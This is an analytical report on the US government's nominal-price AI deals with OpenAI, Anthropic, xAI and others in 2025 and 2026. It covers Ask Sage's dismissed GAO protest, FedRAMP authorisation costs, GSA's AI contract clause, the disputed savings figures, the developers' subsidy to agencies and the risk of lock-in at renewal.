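Reuters wrote that xAI's contract was intensifying competition among the leading developers for government business, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) noted that Elon Musk's company had undercut his "arch-rival" OpenAI. The 58-cent difference can't have mattered to any agency's budget, but it gave xAI publicity and showed that no developer could expect to be the government's only AI supplier.

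The length of xAI's offer probably mattered more than its price. OpenAI's promotion ended in September 2026, but xAI's ran until March 2027. An agency facing its first real bill for ChatGPT could move its staff to Grok and pay almost nothing for nearly six more months. That would weaken OpenAI's position at renewal, as a rival's free year did in the earlier loss-leader example.

GSA officials said in September 2025 that they were trying to lengthen the short deals so that agencies would not "see OEM creep within their infrastructure", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. OEM stands for original equipment manufacturer, GSA's name for the company that makes a product. The officials seem to have worried that suppliers would gradually become hard to remove. Extra months at a nominal price postpone the bill, but they also give employees longer to get used to the product,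 so it isn't obvious that a longer promotion reduces lock-in. Agreeing in advance on a price for the years after the promotion would do more to reduce it.

The terms fit the idea of a loss leader fairly well. OpenAI had paid add-ons ready from the start, and xAI's agreement included an "upgrade path" to enterprise subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits. Both arrangements would let a company sell more to a $1 customer before the promotion ended. This is weaker evidence than ProPublica had from Microsoft's former sales staff, because outsiders are inferring the AI companies' motives from the terms, and a company that mainly wanted publicity or goodwill in Washington might have offered similar ones.

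### Ask Sage's complaint

The legal challenge came from Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells generative AI services to government agencies and other organisations. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, was previously the Air Force's chief software officer. On 15 August 2025, nine days after the first offer, Ask Sage filed protests with GAO against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals. It filed a third against Google's offer shortly after 21 August, on the same basic issues, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement*.

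Ask Sage had an interest in the outcome because it would struggle to sell AI to agencies at a normal price while the best-known products cost a dollar. But its arguments went well beyond its own lost sales. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* gives the most detailed account of them.

On price, Chaillan argued that federal rules require the government to pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on an established catalogue or on the market. He accepted that agencies can negotiate volume discounts, but said no commercial customer gets unlimited use of ChatGPT for $1 a year. That is a fair description of the market, but the legal argument looks weaker, because rules on commercial pricing exist mainly to stop the government from overpaying, and GAO has repeatedly declined to object when a seller chooses to lose money.

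Ask Sage said that GSA had bypassed the requirement to open the work to competition, and that the deals would hinder full and open competition later, once agencies depended on the products. Chaillan stressed that these were one-year deals with "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". This worry is close to the one behind the buying-in rule.

Ask Sage also objected to the products' security. It said ChatGPT Enterprise lacked the FedRAMP authorisation that federal cloud services need, and that neither product met the export-control rules for military technology, which would keep the Defense Department and others from using them for much of their work. Chaillan added that the $1 covered only the ordinary commercial versions, and that agencies would have to pay the regular fees for secure ones. The company also complained that GSA had gone through a reseller, against its own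 strategy.

Some of these claims conflict. Chaillan said the products "can't be used in any meaningful way", but an agency can't become dependent on something it can't use. The claims can be reconciled if employees start with the $1 version for routine work, come to rely on it, and then need the secure version for everything else. The missing features would then help the seller by giving the agency a reason to pay for the secure version. Whether this happened depends on how agencies used the products, and Ask Sage filed its first protests before agencies had had much time to use them.

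### Why GAO would not hear the case

GAO dismissed the protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic offers on 18 December 2025, in two nearly identical decisions.

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 gives GAO authority to review how agencies invite bids and award contracts. Changes to a contract after award are generally a matter of contract administration, which GAO leaves to the agency and the contractor. GSA argued that the $1 price was such a change, and Ask Sage did not dispute this. Ask Sage had asked GAO to end the part of Carahsoft's contract that contained the $1 arrangement, and GAO took that as an admission that the protest concerned an existing contract.

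As an exception, GAO can review modifications that go beyond the scope of the original contract. An agency that added road repairs to a software contract, for example, would be buying something new without the competition that the law requires. After GSA asked for a dismissal, Ask Sage argued that the $1 deals were a "material" expansion of this kind.

GAO did not decide whether they were, because it found that Ask Sage was not entitled to raise the point. Only an "interested party" can protest, meaning an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract. Carahsoft held the contract, and Ask Sage was not competing for it. Ask Sage had been selling its own products through that contract since September 2024, which in GAO's terms made it a supplier to the contractor. Suppliers generally can't challenge changes to the contractor's deal with the government.

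Ask Sage replied that it competed directly with OpenAI and Anthropic because all three were on Carahsoft's price list. GAO accepted that the new prices might hurt Ask Sage's sales, but held that a supplier's lost sales are not the direct interest the rules require. The result is commercially odd, because the company with the clearest reason to object to a $1 competitor had no right to object, while Carahsoft, which held the contract, had agreed to the change.

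A reseller competing with Carahsoft would have been more likely to qualify as an interested party. It would then have had to show that the new price took the contract beyond its original scope, which would have been difficult for ChatGPT because agencies could already order it from the list. The best argument might have been that replacing per-user licences with unlimited use for a whole agency changed what the government was buying as well as the price. GAO has not addressed that argument.

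GAO did not rule on anything else in the complaint. It did not decide whether $1 was a proper price, whether the deals were fair to competitors or risked lock-in, or whether the products were secure enough for federal use. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* reported the outcome as a defeat on technicalities, and Chaillan complained of "exploitative loopholes" that let the government avoid proper competition. GSA kept its one-dollar prices, and its contracting officers remained responsible for guarding against higher prices later.

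## Which security rules came with the deals, and who paid to meet them

Before an agency puts government data into a cloud service, it needs evidence that the service will protect the data. FedRAMP gathers that evidence once for the whole government, so each agency doesn't have to assess the service from scratch. The Obama administration created the programme in 2011. Agencies must use it, though GAO reported in 2024 that nine were using cloud services without an authorisation.

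### What FedRAMP checks

A review covers one service, including who can log in, how the provider encrypts data and isolates customers from one another, whether it records activity on its systems, how it fixes flaws and what it does after a break-in. The service's level depends on how much harm would follow if the government's data leaked, changed or became unavailable, with limited harm at Low, serious harm at Moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm at High. Higher levels require more controls, but none of the three covers classified information.

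RAND's SL1 to SL5 rank attackers, while FedRAMP's levels rank the sensitivity of the customer's data, so authorisation at High does not show that a service could stop a foreign state from stealing the model. Mitch and colleagues suggested tying the two scales together, but FedRAMP's current levels are not linked to RAND's.

FedRAMP's traditional review relies on long written descriptions of each security control. In March 2025 GSA announced a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks and ongoing access to security evidence. The AI products that FedRAMP approved in early 2026 took this route.

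### The provider's bill

The company selling the service pays for most of this. It has to adapt its systems, write the documentation, hire an outside assessor and keep monitoring the service after approval. The government pays its own reviewers at FedRAMP and in the agencies.

Four providers spent an average of $2.25 million each to get FedRAMP authorisation, according to costs once collected by Matt Goodrich, a former director of the programme. Federal Times reported that this average comprised $1.1 million for engineering, $400,000 for documentation, $500,000 for the outside assessment and $250,000 for reviews and updates. Monitoring cost another $1 million a year. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported at the time that one provider spent a little under $500,000 and another a little over $4 million. All four had gone through an older and slower process.

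More recent figures are somewhat lower. Security Boulevard (2024) reports survey results from GAO's report showing that 13 providers had spent $12.4 million on initial authorisation, an average of about $950,000, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. None of these numbers is very reliable, because GAO found little data on actual costs, and the providers and agencies that gave estimates had calculated them in different ways. The figures also predate 20x, so they are only a rough guide to what the AI companies spent.

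Because the provider pays the assessor, the assessor has a reason to keep the provider happy. ProPublica reported that two assessors recommended GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service, although a former FedRAMP reviewer said the assessors had been unable to vet it fully. One assessor denied this and the other did not respond. GSA told ProPublica that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for assessors who meet ethical and contractual standards.

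### Where each product stood

Claude for Government already had FedRAMP High authorisation when Anthropic offered it for $1 in August 2025. ChatGPT Enterprise had no FedRAMP authorisation when OpenAI made its offer, and Ask Sage was right about that part of its complaint. Agencies could still order ChatGPT Enterprise if their own security staff approved it, so OpenAI's deal did not depend on passing a FedRAMP review first.

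ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini for Government and Perplexity all reached Low by early 2026, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. xAI's Grok was not among the first three. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API, through which other software uses its models, had moved up to Moderate. The company's security and engineering teams had put the required measures in place, collected the evidence and taken both products through the review.

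OpenAI offers agencies a separate FedRAMP version of ChatGPT that lacks some of the commercial product's features, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. Keeping this second version up to date after approval presumably costs money each year, and OpenAI would not need it without public-sector customers.

### GSA's priority review

On 18 August 2025, twelve days after GSA announced the ChatGPT offer, FedRAMP began giving priority to some AI services. FedRAMP's (2025) rules covered chat-style services that federal employees would use routinely. To qualify, a service had to be on GSA's schedule and have business features such as single sign-on. It also needed demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. The provider had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. A price of $1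 must have made it easier to find five interested agencies. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list.

Providers on the list got extra help from FedRAMP staff before they applied. They could apply outside the normal window, and after approval FedRAMP would help encourage agencies to adopt the product. GSA (2025) also said it would let AI companies enter the process without an agency sponsor, because requiring one can hold up a company with few government customers.

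This was a benefit in kind, since the companies got staff time and a better place in the queue without paying for either. Its value depends on what they sold afterwards, because earlier approval can cost a developer money during a nominal-price promotion. The agency in the earlier example costs $80 a year to serve and pays almost nothing, so if it starts three months sooner, the developer loses another $20. The developer benefits later if the agency renews at a profitable price or the authorisation helps win other customers.

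Nobody has published a measurement of how much time or money the priority review saved. ChatGPT Enterprise was supposed to reach Low by early November 2025, but at the end of December GSA expected to complete the first three authorisations in January. That is about five months after the programme started, compared with the two months in the criteria. It may still have been quick for FedRAMP. Microsoft's GCC High took five years, but it is a poor comparison because FedRAMP's reviewers had serious doubts about that product.

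The evidence on cost may improve, because FedRAMP proposed requiring providers to report what their initial authorisations cost, tentatively from 25 March 2026. It would keep the companies' names private. GAO had warned that without consistent figures the White House budget office could not tell whether its effort to reduce FedRAMP's costs was working.

A faster review could also be less thorough. FedRAMP has said it operates with "an absolute minimum of support staff", and former employees told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp for the industry. GSA replied that the programme now has stronger oversight, and OpenAI said 20x had not forced a choice between speed and rigour. If the critics are right, the companies benefited partly from a less thorough review, which would also have given them less reason to improve their security.

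### What these controls do for model weights

Some of the security work probably does make model weights safer. A developer has to load the weights onto the servers that run the model for agencies, and an intruder on those servers might copy them. Strict access control, activity logs and a practised response to break-ins make it harder to steal either the weights or an agency's documents.

However, the review covers only the service. As Mitch and colleagues noted, a developer need not apply all the same controls to its internal systems, and a thief needs only one copy of the weights. A developer can protect an agency's data by guarding the approved service, because the data should exist only there, but to protect the weights it has to guard every system that holds a copy.

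RAND's report on securing weights recommends several measures that a FedRAMP authorisation does not require a developer to take across the company. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, reducing the number of employees who can reach them, and using confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted in memory while the model runs. For the highest security levels, RAND also suggests physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model's answers are short pieces of text, but a large model's weights might fill a terabyte. Copying that much at 100 kilobytes a second would take almost four months, which gives the developer time to notice.

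FedRAMP understandably leaves these measures out, because its job is to protect the agency's documents, and stealing a model's weights doesn't give the thief those documents. Its criteria for the AI priority review don't mention theft of the developer's weights either. The closest criterion requires that what a model learns from training on a customer's data stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.

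The sums are also small. Even if every dollar of a $4 million authorisation happened to protect weights, it would be 0.02 per cent of a $20 billion SL5 programme.

### GSA's AI clause

FedRAMP leaves open many questions that a customer would want a contract to settle, such as how to get its data back. In January 2026 GSA began circulating a standard clause for AI purchases, GSAR 552.239-7001. The draft it published in March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained several duties that would cost a supplier money. GSA revised the draft on 17 June and issued the final text at the end of September.

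| Duty | March 2026 draft | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Segregation | Keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, with access controls and constant monitoring | The June draft did not require a dedicated copy of the service |
| Localisation | Keep the data on agreed premises or in authorised services | The June draft tied storage to FedRAMP-authorised services |
| Incident reporting | Report suspected incidents within 72 hours, send daily updates and keep the evidence for 90 days | The final clause also requires notice of material violations within 72 hours |
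| Portability | Let agencies export their data in open formats, complete enough to rebuild it in another system | The June draft kept the requirement for open formats |

The June draft also made the privacy rules more technical. GSA's March version would have let a supplier's staff read government data when strictly necessary, if they logged and justified the access. The June version called for automated systems that prevent staff from seeing the data at all, and for logs that don't record its content. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) advised companies to budget for changes to their systems.

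The law firm PilieroMazza noted that the June draft gave a safe harbour to developers that already had a FedRAMP authorisation, so they would not have to prove the same protections twice.

Portability can cost a company more than it appears to, because good export tools make it easier for the customer to leave. A company that was counting on lock-in could lose later profits, though the agency would still have to pay to retrain its staff if it switched.

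The March draft provided no separate payment for any of these duties, so a supplier would have to recover the cost through its price. It also did not require developers to protect their ordinary weights. It mentioned those weights only to clarify that agencies could not demand changes to them, and the June draft added that a contractor need not disclose them. The March draft's closest provision to a weight-security rule would have required suppliers to treat models customised for the government as the government's confidential information. But a developer could have followed that rule for the customised copy without making the original model any more secure.

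### The objections and GSA's reply

Suppliers objected to the clause's cost and scope. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, thought the March draft read like a custom defence contract, although agencies buying commercial products are supposed to accept ordinary commercial terms where they can. She thought large companies could absorb the burden or negotiate around it, but smaller ones would struggle. In her example, a small firm selling a document tool built on Claude would have had to answer for Anthropic's compliance with no practical way to check it.

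Tillipman supported several of the duties themselves. She wanted the government to insist on being able to leave a supplier, and thought rules on open data formats served that purpose. She objected to a wider ban on proprietary technology that creates dependence, because it would dictate how a company builds its product.

GSA had received more than 75 comments on the June draft by August. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the clause. Nvidia complained that the draft put duties on companies that publish free models and might never see any government data. Some companies warned that they might have to sell to the government through channels outside GSA. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked for a phased introduction,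 and the Business Software Alliance (2026) wanted changes to the reporting and portability rules.

GSA made some concessions in the final clause, which applies when the government buys AI but not when a contractor only uses it internally (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Subcontractors have to accept the requirements only if they handle government data. A GSA spokesperson said the agency was trying to reduce duplicate compliance work and make the clause more workable for commercial suppliers.

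GSA wanted to give every agency the same protections for its data. Tillipman thought the best defence of a strict standard clause was that most agencies lack the expertise to negotiate such protections themselves. This seems a good reason to have such a clause, but it doesn't settle who should pay for it. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thought parts of the final text could keep technology companies out of the government market.

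The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add it to its schedule contracts in a 6 November update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

### Whether the deals added unpaid duties

The developers had to meet federal security rules, and a dollar per agency covered essentially none of the cost. FedRAMP applies to cloud services at any price, so the dollar deals did not create that requirement. A company selling ChatGPT to agencies at the old price of $191 per user would have faced the same rules, but with more revenue to pay for meeting them.

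The companies also had uses for an authorisation beyond the dollar deals. Claude for Government was already at FedRAMP High when GSA announced Anthropic's $1 offer, so the offer can't have caused the initial expense. Many agencies can rely on the same authorisation, including those that later pay full price. State governments have similar programmes, and OpenAI lists its FedRAMP status alongside an approval from Texas's version, TX-RAMP. Any money a developer would have spent on authorisation anyway isn't an added cost of the dollar deals.

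This reply is weaker for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Agencies had been able to order ChatGPT from the schedule since June 2024, but it had no FedRAMP authorisation fourteen months later. It got one within about half a year of the $1 offer and the start of the priority review. OpenAI might well have sought approval anyway, but the push to get ChatGPT into every agency probably made it do so sooner. Private companies don't generally need a FedRAMP version either, so running one is a continuing cost of OpenAI's public-sector business.

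The AI clause came too late to add much to the cost of the 2025 deals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's one-dollar offers had ended by the time it took effect, so for them it mainly affects sales at the newer metered prices. Google's, xAI's and Perplexity's offers were still running, and contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts, but they would have little financial leverage at those prices. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke the rules, the supplier is liable for the cost of shutting the system down only up to 25 per cent of the order, or about 12 cents on Google's 47-cent offer.

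## Who subsidised whom during the promotional year

By May 2026, federal agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products. If every order was for a product priced at a dollar or less, the companies had collected about $120 in total. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, gave the number of orders in a talk reported in GovExec's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). She said the orders had brought "availability" to about 3.4 million people.

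### How many people had access, and how many used it

Smeltzer counted people who could use a product because their agency had ordered it. In September 2026 GSA again counted people with access, this time roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

That number is surprisingly high, because the executive branch has only about two million civilian employees outside the Postal Service. GSA must have included military personnel or contractors, or counted some people more than once.

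If GSA added up the licences for each product, it counted some employees of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) two or three times. HHS was the first agency to take OpenAI's $1 offer, and it made ChatGPT available to everyone in the department. Two months later it added Claude, and the deputy secretary suggested in an email obtained by FedScoop that staff ask both and compare the answers. By March 2026 the Indian Health Service's *DIS Newsletter* (2026) was giving HHS employees links to ChatGPT and Gemini.

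The Pentagon may account for much of the rest. In December 2025, it opened its AI platform, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini for about 3 million military and civilian personnel. Carahsoft's Khalsa (2026) mentions the platform in *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* while promoting Google's 47-cent offer. But eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* traces it to Google's separate $200 million Pentagon contract. If GSA included these people, many of the 3.5 million had a product that the government was paying for separately.

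GenAI.mil also shows how far use can lag behind access. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million six months later, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, blamed the slow start on confusion about where to find the tool and what the rules allowed. Fortune (2026) put the 1.5 million at about 43 per cent of the Defense Department's workforce, though that count may include people who tried the tool only once.

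OpenAI told FedScoop (*OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026) that it had more than a million users across federal, state and local government. It did not say how many were federal employees, and only federal agencies could get the $1 price. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, found that federal use of AI was still concentrated in a handful of large agencies.

### Testing the $1.4 billion savings figure

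In the same September announcement, GSA said that OneGov had saved the government about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements. The AI savings work out to about $400 for each of the 3.5 million people, roughly twice the $191 a year that agencies used to pay for each ChatGPT user.

GSA calculates savings by subtracting the price an agency paid from the commercial list price and multiplying the result by the quantity, according to a GSA spokesperson in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). Where GSA has no transaction records, it adds the savings that vendors report.

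Calculating savings this way works well for products sold by the unit. But an agency that orders ChatGPT for $1 has bought one item, so whoever calculates the saving has to decide how many licences that item replaces. The estimated saving is largest if they count everyone with access.

Several things could explain the gap between $670 million and $1.4 billion. The $191 was already a government contract price, and the Washington Examiner noted that OpenAI usually charged businesses much more. An average list price of $400 would close the gap. So would counting about two licences per person at $191, as GSA might have done at HHS.

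GSA may also have included AI agreements unrelated to the nominal prices. It lists up to $1 billion in credits from Amazon Web Services under the heading "Enterprise Cloud & AI Platform". Microsoft's free year of Copilot was open to millions of users. If GSA counted a saving of $300 for each of two million users, Copilot alone would add $600 million.

The timing suggests that the way GSA counted OneGov's savings had a lot to do with the increase. On 16 July 2026 GSA's deputy administrator put the total at $1.18 billion, according to MeriTalk, only $30 million more than in May. By August it was $1.6 billion. The number of people with access had hardly changed since May, so new users can't explain a rise of about $400 million in a month. A batch of new reports from vendors, or a change in what GSA included, seems more likely. GSA's announcement doesn't include the breakdown by product that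 would settle the question.

Even a perfect count by this method would exaggerate what agencies saved from their budgets. GSA describes the figure as "estimated cost avoidance", which here means the discount on everything agencies received, including things they would never have bought. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, offered a better standard when she told FedScoop that a deal is good only if you get something you need for less than you were willing to pay. An agency that would have paid $50 for an employee's access gained about $50 from the offer, whatever the list price, but it gained nothing from employees who never logged in.

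### What the offers cost the developers

Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees and would have bought ChatGPT for 50 of them at $191. Under the $1 offer all 1,000 get access and 400 use it. Each of those 400 costs OpenAI $20 a year in computing. There are three ways to measure OpenAI's gift to this agency:

| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| List price forgone | 1,000 × $191 | $191,000 |
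| Sales it would really have made | 50 × $191 | $9,550 |
| Incremental cost | 400 × $20 | $8,000 |

The agency would never have paid most of the $191,000. OpenAI did lose the $9,550 in income, but the only money it spent was the $8,000 for chips and electricity.

The 600 employees who never used ChatGPT cost OpenAI almost nothing. Creating a licence mostly means adding an account to a database, and the model runs only when someone sends it a request. GenAI.mil opened to about 3 million people, but the computing bill depended on the 80,000 who used it.

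The lost sales do matter to the developer's finances. If it had sold the 50 licences, it would have received $9,550 and spent $1,000 on computing, leaving $8,550. Under the offer it collects $1 and spends $8,000, a loss of $7,999, so it ends up $16,549 worse off than with an ordinary sale.

The lost sales across the whole government were probably a small fraction of the list price. Some agencies had cheaper alternatives. If one in ten of the 3.5 million people would otherwise have had a paid licence at $191, the developers gave up about $67 million in revenue.

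### A low and a high estimate of the reverse subsidy

The companies have not published what it cost them to serve agencies at these prices, but two other sets of figures give a rough idea.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, runs its own chatbot, separate from the OneGov offers. The CDC says more than 10,000 staff have used it for over 3 million chats, or about 300 each. It estimates that the chatbot has saved $3.7 million in labour and returned $6.27 for every dollar invested. If the labour savings are the whole return, the CDC has spent about $590,000, or about $59 per user and 20 cents per chat. This spending covers setup and training as well as running the model.

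The other figures come from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs in the second quarter of 2026, or 48 cents of computing for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, a user who used to pay $191 would cost $92 to serve. Most federal employees probably cost less than that, since people with free access are likely to use it less than customers who chose to pay.

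The low estimate is based on 500,000 federal employees using the products during the year, with the models costing $20 per employee to run, about a third of the CDC's total. Twenty trainers and engineers at $250,000 each add $5 million. The estimate excludes security authorisations, on the assumption that the companies would have sought them anyway.

A high estimate assumes 1.5 million users, which is the Pentagon's 43 per cent applied to GSA's 3.5 million, and computing costs of $92 per user. It also assumes that the companies employ 200 people to support agencies, and that each of the five spends $4 million on an authorisation because of its offer.

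| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People who used the products | 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| Computing per user | $20 | $92 |
| Total computing | $10 million | $138 million |
| Training and support staff | $5 million | $50 million |
| Security authorisations | $0 | $20 million |
| Incremental cost | $15 million | $208 million |

Agencies paid next to nothing, so nearly all of this was a subsidy from the developers to the government. The range is very wide and the staffing numbers are guesses, but the companies did provide real help. OpenAI's head of government sales, Felipe Millon, told FedScoop that his company was training and supporting HHS staff directly, although the order had gone through Carahsoft. Google's 47-cent deal included setting up a secure cloud environment for the agency, which takes engineers' time no matter how few employees log in afterwards.

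The computing figure could be far too low if many employees used agents, which can consume far more computing than a chat. If computing cost ten times as much per user as in the high estimate, the total would be about $1.45 billion. A total that high is unlikely because the companies limited this risk in advance. OpenAI's deal ended unlimited use of its advanced models after 60 days, and Anthropic's left out Opus.

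A chip shortage would also raise the real cost if developers had to turn away paying customers to serve agencies. Anthropic was earning about $2 for every dollar it spent on computing, so at that rate a developer would lose roughly twice what the computing cost. But the subsidy would be smaller if many of the users were at the Pentagon, which had its own paid contracts with the developers.

### What the companies received instead of money

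The most obvious return was a chance of later sales. Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts* argued that such discounts "buy loyalty, not efficiency". OpenAI put it more gently, saying OneGov had helped "jump-start partnerships" with dozens of federal organisations.

Some of those sales may have come before the promotions ended. Smeltzer said some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). She did not say what those contracts were worth, and OpenAI has not said how much extra usage its $1 customers bought. Any profit on these purchases would count as surplus, but it would have come from full-priced or negotiated sales.

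An ordinary discount can bring in much more than a token price. The Transportation Department chose Google Workspace under a five-year, $89 million contract. At Google's discounted price of $257.40 per user per year, Workspace for 70,000 employees would cost about $90 million over five years, so the department seems to have paid close to the OneGov price. Google was therefore collecting about $18 million a year for office software from one department while charging 47 cents for Gemini.

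The companies also learned how government employees use their products. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on what those employees typed, but it could still see how much they used ChatGPT and which problems they brought to its support staff. That information helps a company set a price. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected suppliers to come to the renewal talks with figures for each agency's usage and the cost of serving that agency.

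A large department is also a useful reference customer. A state government considering ChatGPT can see that HHS has given it to all its staff. OpenAI's million users already included state and local employees. Because the federal offers, the state sales and OpenAI's fame all grew together, it is hard to tell how many of those customers the $1 price brought in.

Political goodwill is even harder to value. FedScoop noted that the deals followed months of effort by technology executives to improve their relations with the Trump White House and influence its policies. GSA's announcements gave each company friendly publicity. A company worried about regulation might consider such goodwill cheap at $15 million, or even at $200 million, but the deals included no promise of favourable treatment.

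Closer contact with government could in theory bring a developer useful warnings about foreign hackers, but the officials who order chatbots for a health department are rarely the ones who track them.

### What agencies still paid for

The dollar bought access to the software. Agencies usually had to pay separately to connect a model to their own records or adapt it to a particular job. GSA says in its answers to agencies' questions that integration, engineering and cybersecurity services still cost money. One government AI leader told FedScoop that the companies weren't absorbing the cost of integration, and that the offers would be a great idea if they were.

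Murphy replied that an agency would have to pay for integration and maintenance even if it had bought the licence at full price. She is right that the discount is real despite these costs, but a cheap licence can still lead an agency into a project that is expensive overall, particularly one it would not have started at $191 per user.

Staff time may have been the largest cost. The CDC valued 41,460 hours of saved work at $3.7 million, or about $89 an hour. At that rate, an hour spent learning to use a chatbot costs more than the CDC's whole system, which seems to have cost $59 per user. One hour of training for each user would cost about $45 million using the low estimate of users, three times what the developers spent, and about $134 million using the high estimate of 1.5 million users.

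Agencies expected to get this time back. The CDC's figures give an average of only about four hours saved per user since the chatbot began, far below the 95 minutes a day that OpenAI cited from Pennsylvania. Four hours would still make up for an hour of training. Agencies could also try products before signing a long contract, and a NASA procurement official said the deals had helped his agency "really prove value".

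None of this agency spending reduces the reverse subsidy, because the developers received little of it. The government paid its own employees for their time, and integration fees often went to resellers and consultants.

### Whether the subsidy could have crowded out security

The nominal prices left no surplus to spend on weight security, and over the promotional year the direct subsidy went from the companies to the government. The subsidy was small compared with the companies' other business. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), and Anthropic had $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, a total of $29.3 billion for two of the five companies. The 2025 figure probably understates OpenAI's revenue over the promotional year, because its annualised revenue was more than $40 billion in August 2026, about double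 the rate at the end of 2025 (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears*).

| Cost to all five companies | Amount | Share of $29.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | $15 million | 0.05% |
| High estimate | $208 million | 0.7% |
| High estimate plus $67 million in lost sales | $275 million | 0.9% |
| High estimate with ten times the computing cost | $1.45 billion | 4.9% |

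Anthropic spent about $62 million a day on computing in the second quarter of 2026. The high estimate for all five companies over the whole promotion equals less than three and a half days of that spending.

The developers were also spending more than they earned. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). Investors were covering that gap, so in effect they also paid for federal employees to use ChatGPT. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments by the time it filed its prospectus. A company with that much money does not have to cut its security budget to give agencies a cheap chatbot, though its managers could still decide to.

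The comparison with security spending might look very different. Developers don't publish what they spend on securing model weights, and if one spends $50 million a year, even a modest share of the high estimate would be large relative to that. But there is no sign that any developer took its losses on these offers out of its security budget.

The deals are more likely to have taken staff time away from weight security. Engineers who can set up access controls and activity logs for a FedRAMP review could also secure the internal systems that hold copies of the weights, and they are hard to hire quickly, even for a company with billions of dollars. OpenAI's security staff helped take ChatGPT through its authorisations, so their other work had to wait or go to someone else.

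## Lock-in, renewal and the move to metered prices in 2026

The developers could recover the cost of the promotional year only if agencies kept using the products and later paid much more for them. In March 2026, about six months before the first offers ended, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman warned in a paper that agencies would then be in a weak position to bargain.

### Tillipman's argument

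Tillipman treats the one-dollar offers as loss leaders, and FedScoop quotes her calling the price "a nominal cost that makes the transaction sound exciting and low risk". An official can approve a $1 order without asking hard questions about what the product will cost over several years. The larger expenses, such as renewing the product and building it into the agency's routines, come later, when the agency is less able to refuse them.

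Older software often makes switching technically difficult, for instance by storing customers' records in a format no other product can read. Tillipman accepts that the AI deals may not do this, but she thinks agencies come to depend on the tools through habit. Employees learn which prompts produce a usable draft, keep their projects in the tool and rearrange their work around it. The agency may also lose the skills it would need to manage without the supplier. At a webinar in August 2026, she gave herself as an example, saying she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that held her projects.

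Habit is a switching cost, like the $90 in the earlier two-year example, and it can be large. Suppose 400 employees use ChatGPT regularly and each would need five hours to set up the same work in another product. At the CDC's rate of about $89 an hour, switching would cost the agency $178,000 in staff time. Their licences cost $76,400 a year at the old price of $191 each. If a rival also charged $191, OpenAI could more than triple its price before switching saved the agency money in the first year. If each employee needed only one hour, OpenAI could still raise its price by almost half.

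An agency has the most bargaining power before it adopts a product, when it can still say no without losing anything. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," Tillipman wrote. She urged agencies to secure terms early and make sure they could leave.

Agencies had little information to plan for renewal. Carahsoft told Gemini customers that they would have to renew at a per-user price, and ChatGPT customers that the price would depend on their number of users. It told Claude customers only when their access would end. GSA's August 2026 list of agreements likewise gave an end date for each nominal-price offer, but no price afterwards. GSA had evidently obtained price protection from some suppliers, since the same list showed that Snowflake, a data-storage company, guaranteed agencies 20 per cent off computing until September 2027.

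Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, made the same complaint to FedScoop. He said the companies wanted him to build his workflows around their products so that he would be stuck when the price went from a dollar a year to "a million dollars a minute".

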